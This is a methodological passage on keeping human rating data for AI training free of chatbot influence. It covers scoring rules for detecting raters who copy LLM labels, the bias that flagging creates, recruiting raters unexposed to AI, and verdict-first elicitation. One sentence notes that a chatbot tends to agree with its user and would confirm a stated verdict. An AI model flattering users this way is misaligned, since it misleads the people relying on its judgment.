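When raters only click on answers, a developer can still look for copying in the labels. But flagging raters whose labels match a chatbot's too often would flag many honest people, because current models agree with people about as much as people agree with each other. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 LLMs and three doctoral students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the students' agreement with each other averaged 0.61 in the seven studies where they agreed most. All models but the oldest agreed with the students at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the students' agreement with each other fell to 0.28, while the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44, so on those tasks an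 honest person could easily match a chatbot more closely than they match a colleague.

Another crude check is to look for raters whose labels are similar. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 14 of the 44 researchers who had seen LLM use cited high similarity between workers' answers as a sign of it. But honest raters also give similar labels whenever the items are easy. A better method combines the two checks by measuring what raters' labels have in common beyond what they share with the AI's. It builds on an older idea called peer prediction.

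### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores a rater by how their answers relate to other raters' answers, so a developer can reward careful work without knowing the right answers. The simplest version pays two raters whenever they give the same label. But if only 5 percent of messages are toxic, two raters who answer "not toxic" every time without reading anything will always be paid.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a solution that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed for yes-or-no questions. A rater gains a point for agreeing with a peer on the same item, and loses a point when their answer to one item matches the peer's answer to a different one. Suppose two raters both say yes to 40 percent of items, both say no to 30 percent, and disagree on the rest, so they agree 70 percent of the time. If each says yes 55 percent of the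 time, their answers to different items match 50.5 percent of the time, and each scores the difference, 0.195, on average. Someone who always says yes matches an honest peer 55 percent of the time on both the same item and different items, and so scores zero on average.

Shnayder and colleagues extended this to questions with more than two possible labels, with a method called correlated agreement. It counts two labels as agreeing if they appear on the same item more often than they would by chance. "Joyful" could then agree with "happy" but not with "sad".

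All of this assumes that raters have nothing in common except their careful judgment of the item. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that students who grade each other's essays can see the length and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If they all grade on those, they may agree more, and so earn more, than students who read the essays. Gao and colleagues proved that no scoring rule based only on the raters' reports can guarantee that honest effort earns the most, unless the developer already knows how honest answers are distributed. Such a rule can't distinguish a useful common signal from a useless one. A chatbot's answers are a much more convenient common signal than essay length, since raters can get them for almost any question.

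Gao and colleagues recommend having trusted evaluators check a random sample of items. Raters earn more for agreeing with the evaluators on those items and a fixed amount for the rest. On moral questions, this would pay raters to guess the evaluators' views. Peer prediction has a similar weakness. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), which proposes a way to score rankings, notes that rewarding agreement can encourage people to suppress judgments they expect few others to share.

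### Grouping items by the AI's answer

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, add the AI's own labels to the calculation. The proof by Gao and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because the score no longer depends only on what raters report. The method, called the conditioned correlated agreement mechanism, has five steps:

1. The developer has an LLM label the items, or a sample of them.
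2. The developer groups the items by the LLM's label, for example "permissible" and "wrong".
3. For each item a rater judged, the developer picks a random peer who judged the same item and adds a point if the two agree.
4. The developer then picks another item from the same group that the peer judged, and subtracts a point if the rater's label for the original item matches the peer's label for this other one.
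5. The developer averages the results within each group, then combines the groups in proportion to their size.

Suppose an AI labels ten cases "permissible", and two raters, working alone, both label the same three cases "wrong" and the other seven "permissible". The raters agree on every case, so their agreement rate is 1. Pairing one rater's label for a case with the other's label for a different case gives 90 possible pairs, and the labels match in 48 of them, a rate of 0.53. Each rater's score is the difference between the two rates, 1 − 0.53 = 0.47.

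A third rater copies the AI and calls all ten cases permissible. This rater agrees with each of the other two on 0.7 of the cases, but their labels for different cases also match 0.7 of the time, so the score is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. If two raters both copy the AI, their labels always match, whether for the same case or different cases, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

Without the grouping, copying the AI would usually score higher than thinking. If we add ten cases that the AI calls wrong, and both honest raters call the same three of them permissible, two copiers would agree on all 20 cases but match on only 9 of every 19 pairs of different cases. Without groups, they would score 0.53, the same as two honest raters who agreed perfectly. Real people agree less than perfectly, so they would usually score lower than the copiers.

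With groups, disagreeing with the AI earns points only if other raters disagree with it on the same cases. If two raters each disagree with the AI on three of the ten cases, but only two of those cases are the same, their score falls to 0.24. If only one is the same, the score is 0.02, about what chance would produce.

### Simple and sophisticated copying

In the example, the copier's chatbot gave the same labels as the developer's. In practice, an LLM often answers differently when asked again, so two copiers may have something in common that the developer's labels don't capture. Whether the method works depends on how much they have in common beyond those labels.

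Zhang and colleagues call copying naive if, on each item, the rater either reports their honest judgment or ignores it completely, by copying the AI or clicking at random. Honest work earns a higher score than such copying as long as, within the groups, the labels of two honest raters are more strongly related than those of two copiers or of a copier and an honest rater.

A more sophisticated rater may form an opinion and then blend it with the AI's, for instance by answering "wrong" whenever either of them thinks so. Protecting against every such strategy requires much more. Once the developer has accounted for its own AI labels, the copied labels must carry almost no further information about the right answer. They must also be almost unrelated to each other, apart from what the right answer explains. Zhang and colleagues show that when these conditions fail, blending can score higher than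 honest rating. In the most extreme version of their example, two raters who blend score twice as much as two honest ones.

To test which conditions hold, Zhang and colleagues had each of five models label real items three times. They used two sets of labels to represent copied labels and one to represent the developer's. The strict conditions failed even when all three sets came from the same model, because the copied labels remained related to each other and to human labels. The condition for naive copying held when the developer used the same model as the copiers, except for GPT-4 on a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. In that case, the remaining relationship between two sets of copied labels was 0.256, compared with 0.225 between two people's labels, where 0 means unrelated.

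Zhang and colleagues regard blending as impractical and closer to malice than to laziness. But people who take advice often do something similar. In Tamura and colleagues' trolley experiment, less confident people were more likely to defer to ChatGPT. A rater who defers only when unsure isn't copying naively, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. If they keep the disagreements with the AI that most other raters share, they could still score well even though many of their verdicts came from the AI.

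### Tests with simulated cheaters

Nobody knows which workers in a real dataset copied from an AI, so Zhang and colleagues treated the labels in two existing datasets as honest and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. One dataset contains 3,459 social media comments on political news from August 2021. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each comment was hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contains 10,461 pairs of LLM answers to the same prompt. People recruited through Prolific compared the answers in each pair on a five-point scale, much as raters do for RLHF.

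Some cheaters copied an LLM on every item, some answered at random, and others gave the most common label 90 percent of the time. In the main test, each kind made up between 0 and 20 percent of the pool. The measure of success is the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the average AUC on the preference data for each model the cheaters copied.

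| Model copied | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement without groups | Agreement only where raters differ from the AI | Estimated error rates | Conditioned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

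The fifth column shows a standard statistical method that estimates the right answers and each worker's error rates together. It matched or beat the conditioned method for every model except GPT-4, probably because the weaker models' preferences were so unlike people's that workers who copied them looked careless. GPT-4's labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. In the worst tenth of the GPT-4 trials, the AUC of every older method fell to 0.45 or below, meaning cheaters tended to score higher than real workers. The corresponding figure for the conditioned method was 0.77.

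The advantage was much smaller for GPT-4 copiers in the social media data, where the conditioned method beat ungrouped correlated agreement by only 0.01 or 0.02. Its main benefit is consistency, which is valuable because a developer rarely knows what kind of cheaters it has. Across all 20 combinations of model and task, the method's average AUC stayed between 0.78 and 0.94, while each alternative fell to 0.68 or lower at least once. The method also doesn't need AI labels for every item, since labeling half was enough to beat the ungrouped version in nearly every case.

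Still, an AUC of 0.85 is far too low to justify dismissing raters. Suppose a pool of 1,000 raters includes 100 cheaters, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that catches 80 of the cheaters would also flag about 240 honest raters. A stricter threshold that flags only 45 honest raters would miss 57 of the cheaters.

### Better models and more copying

GPT-4 was the strongest model in these tests, and current models are much better. This makes the older methods less useful, because people who copy a good model don't look like careless workers. It may also weaken the conditioned method, which works only if honest raters share something that the AI's labels lack. Zhang and colleagues warn that if LLMs clearly surpass people at a task, what people share beyond the AI may be their common mistakes, which the method would reward.

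It is uncertain how much information people still share that current models can't supply. Nakamura and colleagues found that the LLMs disagreed with each other most on texts that also divided the students, so perhaps people depart from the AI mainly on contested items, where they also agree least among themselves. The amount probably varies by task. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and McKay, 2025) found that an LLM was statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator on a dataset of movie ratings, but not on one of fact-checked political claims. A developer could test a particular task by having a reference panel label a sample without AI and calculating the panel's scores. If the scores are close to zero, the method won't work for that task.

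The method also weakens as copying becomes more common, and in these tests LLM copiers never made up more than a fifth of the pool. An honest rater earns points only when paired with another honest rater, so in the ten-case example an honest rater's average score is 0.47 times the honest share of the pool. If 84 percent of raters copied, the rate of suspected AI use in the drone survey on Mechanical Turk, that average would be 0.07, close to the copiers' zero. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes the same difficulty with lazy raters. When everyone makes little effort, each rater is scored against peers' noisy answers, so the scores are noisy too.

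### Raters who use a different AI

The developer has to guess which AI the raters consult. When Zhang and colleagues used labels from the wrong model in their tests, copied labels often remained clearly related to human ones, which would give copiers a positive score. To address this, they calculate the score separately with each likely model and keep the lowest. This worked well when copiers chose at random between two models, but the developer knew which two.

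Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Both studies used questions with checkable answers, and models may agree less on moral ones. Zhang and colleagues expect the older methods to find copiers who each use a different model, because their labels would have little in common. Overlap between models makes these copiers harder to find with those methods, but it also makes the developer's choice of model less critical.

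A rater could also ask the chatbot which reply most people would prefer, rather than which is better. The chatbot might then predict the disagreements with its own view that earn points. There is some evidence that such instructions affect LLMs' ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) told LLMs to judge texts as a member of a particular demographic group. This moved their ratings closer to those of real people in majority groups, but further from those of real people in minority groups. A developer could add labels from such prompts to its list of likely sources, but because the developer keeps each rater's lowest score, every addition can also lower the scores of honest raters.

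### Honest raters who agree with the AI

A rater who thinks carefully about all ten cases and finds each one permissible submits the same labels as a rater who copied the AI's. Both score zero, and nobody can distinguish them using any calculation based on labels alone. The score also undervalues the careful rater's work, because an independent verdict is informative even when it matches the AI's.

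Excluding low scorers can therefore distort a dataset even if nobody cheats. Suppose three of the ten cases that the AI calls permissible concern assisted dying. Half the raters call those three wrong, and the other half call all ten permissible. Raters in the first half score 0.47 when paired with each other and 0 when paired with the rest, or about 0.23 on average. Raters in the second half always score 0. If the developer dropped everyone who scored 0, only the raters who called assisted dying wrong would remain, even though the original pool was evenly divided.

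These false flags fall on raters who share the AI's opinion, so the remaining labels are biased against that opinion whether or not it is right. This is a worse problem than false flags in a log of AI use, which do little harm if they fall on raters at random.

People with unusual views also score badly. If only 5 percent of raters called the three cases wrong, they would rarely be paired with each other and would score about 0.02. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for checking whether LLMs can replace human annotators, has the same limit, since the diversity of labels alone can't distinguish a minority perspective from noise. Its results also show that a pooled comparison can hide failures in particular groups. Four LLMs passed as substitutes for a whole pool of annotators, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

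Honest raters from some groups may be more likely to be suspected of copying an AI. Without instructions to judge as a member of any group, the 23 models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested rated politeness, intimacy and offensiveness most like White and college-educated annotators. If the same is true of the developer's AI, honest White and college-educated raters would look more like copiers. Raters from small groups would lose points because few of their peers share their disagreements with the AI. Both effects follow from how the score works, but their size in practice is unknown. Comparing raters only with others from their own group would help the small groups, if the developer has enough raters in each.

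Velutharambath and colleagues raise ethical concerns about penalizing workers on unreliable signals, so a low score should lead to further checks rather than a penalty. The developer could ask low scorers to judge a few dozen new items on a supervised call, then compare how often they agree with the AI on the call and in their ordinary work. Raters who honestly share the AI's views should agree with it about as often in both settings, while those who copy it would probably agree less on the call. Because raters are compared only with themselves, nobody is marked down for an opinion. Scores are also safer to use as averages, for instance to compare two suppliers of raters on the same items, because the developer can then act without accusing any individual rater.

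## Recruiting raters with different exposure to AI

A developer can restrict, log or look for AI use during a task, but raters are still influenced by what they have picked up from chatbots at home. The developer can recruit some people who use AI little or not at all, so that this influence doesn't reach the whole pool. It can also recruit people who use different systems, in the hope that the systems' errors partly cancel out.

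### What a mixed pool gains

In the example of the 25 raters, everyone gives half the weight to the same AI, and the average has a variance of 0.0725. Suppose that 10 of the 25 have no exposure to AI. The AI's error then enters the average with a weight of 15/25 × 1/2 = 0.3 instead of 0.5:

raters' own errors: (15 × 0.25 + 10 × 1)/625 = 0.022

the AI's error: 0.3² × 0.25 = 0.0225

total: 0.0445

Now suppose all 25 raters are exposed, but they are split evenly among three equally accurate systems whose errors correlate at 0.6. The average of the three systems' errors has a variance of 0.25 × (1 + 2 × 0.6)/3 = 0.183. Raters give their system's answer half the weight, so a quarter of this variance carries over to the pool's average. The raters' own errors add 0.01, which brings the total to about 0.056.

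| Pool | Variance, 25 verdicts on one item | Variance, 10,000 similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| All exposed to the same AI | 0.0725 | 0.0625 |
| All exposed, three systems | 0.0558 | 0.0459 |
| All exposed, 25 systems | 0.0485 | 0.0385 |
| 40% unexposed, the rest share one AI | 0.0445 | 0.0226 |
| 40% unexposed, the rest use three systems | 0.0385 | 0.0166 |
| Nobody exposed | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

Even giving every rater a different AI would help less than including 10 unexposed raters. In the large dataset, using three AI systems would match a pool with 40 percent unexposed raters only if the systems' errors correlated at 0.04.

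These figures assume that everyday exposure to AI affects raters as much as AI advice on the case itself, which probably greatly overstates its effect. If exposed raters gave the AI only a tenth of the weight, the fully exposed pool of 25 would have a variance of 0.035, and replacing 10 of them with unexposed people would raise it slightly. In the large dataset, making 40 percent of the raters unexposed would still remove 64 percent of the shared error, whatever weight the others gave the AI.

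### How far AI systems share errors

Measurements of the correlation between systems vary widely. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting study described earlier, correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in research it cites. In Kohli's panel, the model pairs' correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. At a correlation of 0.77, splitting the 25 raters among three systems would lower the variance only to 0.063.

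Choosing systems from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read the judgments from the models' internal activity. With one kind, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With the other kind, that share was slightly higher across families.

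The reason is that two models also accept some of the same false claims by coincidence. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

and a lower ρ shrinks only the second term. Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8 percent. Replacing one with a model from another family lowers this to 8.2 percent if the new model is equally accurate, but only to 9.5 percent if it accepts 25 percent of false claims. Sending raters to a less accurate chatbot for the sake of variety can therefore cancel most of the gain.

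Whether two models come from the same company also only weakly predicts whether they make the same errors. On one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues analyzed, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. The rate was more than 5 points higher when either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher.

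Models that fail on the same question may also fail in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models it covers failed together on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs would suggest. On multiple-choice questions, the models almost never all failed. The variances in the table still hold because they depend only on pairs, but a developer should expect more items on which every system misleads its users.

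All of these tasks have checkable answers. The best evidence on moral questions comes from *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), in which human annotators and several models judged 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with each other on 91.2 percent of verdicts, compared with 88.1 percent for the annotators.

Each of the three models disagreed with the annotators' majority on about 11 percent of cases. Because every case had two possible verdicts, these figures imply that two models both disagreed with the majority on about 7 percent of cases, compared with 1.3 percent if their disagreements were independent. That is a correlation of about 0.56, close to the 0.6 in the example. It may be somewhat too high because only three people judged each case, and if two of them happened to give an unusual verdict, all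 the models would seem to err together.

The models resembled each other even more in their reasons. Models and the annotators chose which moral principles made an everyday act wrong. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap averaged 0.69 between two models' choices and 0.42 between two people's. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the values that models mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people. Raters who use different chatbots will therefore often read similar arguments.

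### Measuring exposure

A developer could ask each rater five questions:

- How often have you used a chatbot in the past three months?
- Which chatbots do you use, and which one most?
- What do you use them for?
- How often do you ask one about a personal problem, or whether something was right or wrong, and how often do you follow its advice?
- Do you read the AI summaries above search results, or use AI built into other products?

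Existing surveys supply tested wording for most of these. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults how often they use chatbots, which ones they use and for what. Their frequency scale distinguishes people who use chatbots several times a day (12 percent) from those who use them almost constantly (4 percent). Their closest question to moral advice was about emotional support or advice, for which 10 percent of adults and 20 percent of those under 30 use chatbots.

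Adding the answers into one score would hide whether a rater asks AI for advice on personal and moral questions, which matters most for moral rating. A programmer who uses a chatbot all day for code may never have asked it about right and wrong, while someone who uses one twice a month may do so only to discuss their marriage. If only such advice affects moral verdicts, the developer can count people who use AI just for work as unexposed. These people are much easier to find than non-users, and more like other users in age and schooling. But nobody has tested whether their moral verdicts are free of AI influence.

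Self-reports are also imprecise, since few people remember how often they asked a chatbot something. Raters could share their chat histories, as the ChatGPT users in Sehgal and colleagues' study did, but histories that include moral advice would be among the most private data a developer could collect.

### Who uses AI and who doesn't

About half of American adults and two thirds of people in the EU don't use generative AI, though surveys define use differently. The table combines figures from Gottfried and colleagues and from Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026).

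| Survey | Group | Share who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| US, February 2026, any chatbot use | All adults | 49% |
| | Ages 18 to 29 | 66% |
| | Ages 30 to 49 | 61% |
| | Ages 50 to 64 | 42% |
| | Ages 65 and over | 23% |
| | Lower income | 41% |
| | Upper income | 66% |
| EU, 2025, use in the past three months | Ages 16 to 74 | 33% |
| | Ages 16 to 24 | 64% |
| | Ages 65 to 74 | 7% |
| | High level of education | 49% |
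| | Medium level of education | 26% |
| | Low level of education | 22% |
| | Denmark | 48% |
| | Romania | 18% |

AI use rises with education in the United States too. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* summarizes Census Bureau data from June 2025, in which 74.9 percent of people with a bachelor's degree said that they or someone in their household had used AI, compared with 29.6 percent of those who had not finished high school. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) also shows use rising with each level of education.

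Differences between countries are even larger. In the first quarter of 2026, 70.1 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 31.3 percent in the United States and 17.8 percent worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The US figure is far below Gottfried and colleagues' 49 percent, probably because the two sources measure use differently. A developer comparing its rater pool with the public should therefore ask its raters the survey's question word for word.

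### Why a gap between users and non-users proves little

Users and non-users may give different verdicts for reasons other than AI, such as age. Suppose two age groups, people under 30 and people 65 and over, are equal in size and use chatbots at the rates in the table. Suppose also that 60 percent of the younger group and 40 percent of the older group approve of some act, and that AI has no effect on anyone's verdict. The younger group would make up 74 percent of users and 31 percent of non-users, so 55 percent of users and 46 percent of non-users would approve, a nine-point gap due entirely to age.

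Users and non-users may also differ in outlook. Six in ten Americans who don't use chatbots say lack of interest is a major reason, and many cite worries about privacy or accuracy. But groups that use chatbots more aren't always more enthusiastic about AI. Americans under 30 use chatbots most, yet 48 percent of them expect AI to harm society, compared with 35 percent of those 65 and over.

Raters' attitudes toward AI can affect their judgments even on questions with clear answers. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking AI-suggested labels left more of the AI's errors uncorrected if they viewed AI more favorably. More than half of the annotators skipped the survey about their views, and they performed much like those who viewed AI favorably. A developer therefore can't assume that raters who skip the exposure questions resemble those who answer them.

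Raters' verdicts can also resemble a chatbot's without having been influenced by it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the errors of human forecasters with those of LLMs in five subject areas. For questions settled before ChatGPT existed, the two error patterns had a correlation of 0.87, presumably because the models had learned from human writing. That figure is very uncertain because it is based on only five areas, but ChatGPT can't have caused the human errors.

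The developer can measure the effect of exposure most directly by paying a random half of its chatbot users to stop using AI for two months. Any systematic difference between the halves would then be due to the break. But this would measure only the influence that fades within two months, and some participants would secretly keep using AI.

### Quotas and weights

Quotas can at least remove the effect of measured differences. In the example with two age groups, the developer could recruit 250 people in each of four cells: young users, young non-users, old users and old non-users. Comparing users with non-users of the same age would then show no gap. Three levels of exposure, three age groups and two levels of education would make 18 cells, and some would be hard to fill.

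How the developer should then weight the results depends on what it wants to know. To represent the public as it is, the developer weights each cell by its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Old non-users make up 38.5 percent of this population but 25 percent of the pool, so each gets a weight of 1.54. Old users each get a weight of 0.46. Unequal weights reduce precision, and here 1,000 raters give about as much precision as 835 equally weighted ones.

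To estimate what the public would think without AI, the developer uses only the non-users' ratings and weights them so that each age group counts in proportion to its share of the public. In the example this gives the correct approval rate of 50 percent, while a random sample of non-users would give 46 percent. The estimate relies on 500 raters instead of 1,000. It also assumes that young people who avoid chatbots think as other young people would have thought without chatbots, and weighting can't test that assumption.

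Excluding AI users may also remove useful knowledge. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), a study with very small groups of annotators, found that frequent users were good at recognizing AI-written text. When raters judge whether a reply is sincere or formulaic, some of the difference between users and non-users could come from skill rather than bias.

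### What preference datasets record

At least one public dataset records its raters' exposure to AI. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people on Prolific in late 2023, had them talk with 21 LLMs about topics including values and controversies, and collected their ratings of the replies. Before the conversations, participants said how familiar they were with LLMs, whether they had used them directly or inside other products, how often, and for what.

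Of these participants, 84 percent had used an LLM and 10 percent were not familiar with LLMs at all. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 18 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The questions and populations differ, but the gap suggests that people who rate AI online were already much more exposed to it than the public.

Researchers should be able to use the dataset to test whether familiarity predicts verdicts, but no published analysis seems to have done so. Kirk and colleagues tested whether gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion predicted which topics people raised, but did not include familiarity. They do suggest that social scientists could use the data to study how exposure to LLMs affects attitudes.

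Following up with the same raters could show how their verdicts change as they use AI more. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the 1,500 original participants two years later and again recorded their LLM use and stated preferences. If heavy users were more likely to return, the change among returning participants would misrepresent the original pool.

### Finding non-users and checking their answers

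Non-users are common in the population but scarce on the websites where developers find raters. This scarcity also makes false answers more damaging. Suppose 5 percent of AI users claim to be non-users to qualify. If 51 percent of the population are non-users, fewer than one in 20 of the people who qualify would be lying. If only 16 percent are non-users, as in PRISM, about one in five would be lying. If 5 percent are non-users, about half would be lying, and a quota of 10 unexposed raters would contain only about five who were actually unexposed. The variance in the example would then be 0.056 instead of 0.0445, no better than splitting an exposed pool among three systems.

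The developer can reduce false claims by asking about AI use among many other habits, before participants know which answers qualify. Offering extra pay to non-users would attract more of them, but also more people pretending to be non-users. Platform profiles can't replace these questions, since Kirk and colleagues found that some participants' details on Prolific were outdated or wrong. Choosing a different platform could help, because suspected AI use varies a lot between platforms.

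Recruiting by post, by phone or through local organizations would reach more people who really don't use AI, but each rater would cost more. Many of these raters would be older and less used to online work, so they may need training and a simpler rating page. If they make more careless errors, some of the benefit is lost.

### Influence that reaches non-users

People who never open a chatbot still encounter AI-generated opinions. Six in ten American adults read the AI summaries above search results, and another one in ten are unsure whether they do. Non-users also talk to friends who have asked a chatbot, and read articles that an AI helped write.

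A small amount of such influence matters little in a pool of 25 but a lot in a large dataset. If the 10 unexposed raters gave the AI's view a tenth of the weight in their verdicts, the pool's variance would rise only from 0.0445 to 0.048. The same influence would raise the variance of the average of 4,000 non-users' verdicts on similar cases from 0.00025 to 0.0027. This is still far below the 0.0625 for exposed raters, so non-users remain a useful comparison even if no one is completely unexposed.

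The effect of a chatbot may also depend on who else its users talk to. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions about 50 controversial statements, with LLMs playing both the group members and the chatbot they consulted. After several rounds, a chatbot instructed to be neutral had changed the average rating on a five-point scale by 0.123 points in groups of similar members and by 0.069 points in mixed groups. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push each other toward extremes, so a neutral chatbot has more to counteract.

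If the same is true of real people, a developer might want raters who differ in their social circles as well as in their exposure to AI. But both changes are small, and group size may explain part of the difference, since the similar groups had four members and the mixed ones had seven. An LLM may also persuade other LLMs more easily than it persuades people. Grisold and Schneider present the results as hypotheses for later research.

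### Raters who start using AI

The number of non-users among the raters will fall after recruitment as some of them start using AI. Pew Research Center surveys show that the share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34 percent in 2025 to 44 percent in 2026, so about 15 percent of non-users took it up within a year. Among non-users aged 30 to 49, about 24 percent did. These rates are approximate because the survey question changed slightly. At 15 percent a year, only about seven of 10 unexposed raters would still be unexposed after two years, and the variance in the example would rise from 0.0445 to 0.051.

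Knowing whether non-users plan to start using AI helps somewhat in choosing whom to recruit. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 40 percent of non-users said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, while 21 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to. Recruiting only those who are not at all likely to start would keep the non-user quota filled for longer, but it would also select people with an unusual outlook on AI.

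Rating work also exposes people to AI. Someone who spends 20 hours a week comparing chatbots' answers to moral questions soon learns how chatbots argue, even if they never use one at home. The developer can limit this exposure by giving non-users mostly cases without model output, or by replacing them after a few months. It should also record the date of each verdict and the rater's exposure to AI at that time, so that it can keep the verdicts a non-user gave before starting to use AI.

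## Asking for a verdict before showing model output

A rating page that shows a suggested label or an AI-written critique exposes even raters who have never used a chatbot to AI output. In two-stage elicitation, raters record their own verdict before seeing that output, then give a second verdict. The displayed output can't have influenced the first verdict, and the developer can compare the two to measure how much it changes raters' judgments.

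### How the two stages work

1. The rater reads the whole case without any model output about it.
2. The rater gives a verdict and a confidence rating. The page locks both, then asks for a short reason.
3. The page shows the AI output.
4. The rater gives a second verdict and confidence rating, which may be the same as the first.
5. The tool stores both verdicts, their times and the exact output shown.

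Psychologists have long studied advice in much the same way. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used the procedure with 348 crowd workers, who made predictions such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants read a profile, made a prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then read an AI's prediction and explanation, and had to select the facts the explanation relied on before they could move on and make a final prediction. Without such a check, a rater who skips the advice looks the same as one who reads and rejects it.

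The first screen should let raters say they are unsure, because they rarely say so after seeing an AI's answer. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7 percent. A developer that collects verdicts only after showing AI output would learn little about which moral cases people find undecidable.

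Reasons help a developer interpret a verdict, but writing them takes effort. *Why it is worth making an effort with GenAI* (2025) describes a study in which 20 people used two AI assistants, one of which required them to write their own rationale first. That assistant led to better decisions, but participants found the writing burdensome. Choosing from a list of ready-made reasons is quicker, but the list shows every rater the same considerations. Showing it only after the verdict is locked avoids that problem.

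The tool should generate the AI output without knowing the rater's verdict. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) argues that people who think about a decision before asking for advice are more likely to reveal their own view when they ask, which anchors the adviser. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024), by the same researchers, found that people revealed their view in 20 to 50 percent of requests for quantitative advice. If the second stage were an open chat, many raters would probably start by stating their verdict, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user would then confirm it.

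Changing a verdict should also take no more work than keeping it. In *Bias in the Loop*, people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Those who had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, including fewer of the wrong ones. If raters had to write a new reason only when they changed their verdict, some would keep it to save time.

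### Weight of advice

Weight of advice is the share of the distance between a rater's first verdict and the AI's answer that the rater covers in the second verdict:

weight of advice = (final verdict − first verdict) / (AI's answer − first verdict)

Suppose a rater scores the wrongness of reading a teenager's diary at 3 out of 10, sees the AI's answer of 7, and moves to 5. The weight is (5 − 3)/(7 − 3) = 0.5, the same as in the example of the 25 raters. The weight is 0 if the rater doesn't move, 1 if they adopt the AI's answer, negative if they move away from it, and above 1 if they go past it.

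The formula is undefined when the first verdict equals the AI's answer and erratic when the two are close. If the AI had answered 4, moving by a single point would give a weight of 1 or −1, depending on the direction. Over many verdicts, dividing the total movement toward the AI's answers by the total initial distance from them gives a steadier figure than averaging the individual weights. For yes-or-no verdicts, the nearest equivalent is the share of disagreements in which the rater switches to the AI's answer.

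People also change their verdicts without any advice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Changes within a session are probably rarer, since raters remember what they just said, but a developer should still ask a random group to reconsider without showing them any AI output. The developer can calculate this group's weight using the AI answers they never saw, then subtract it from the weight for everyone else.

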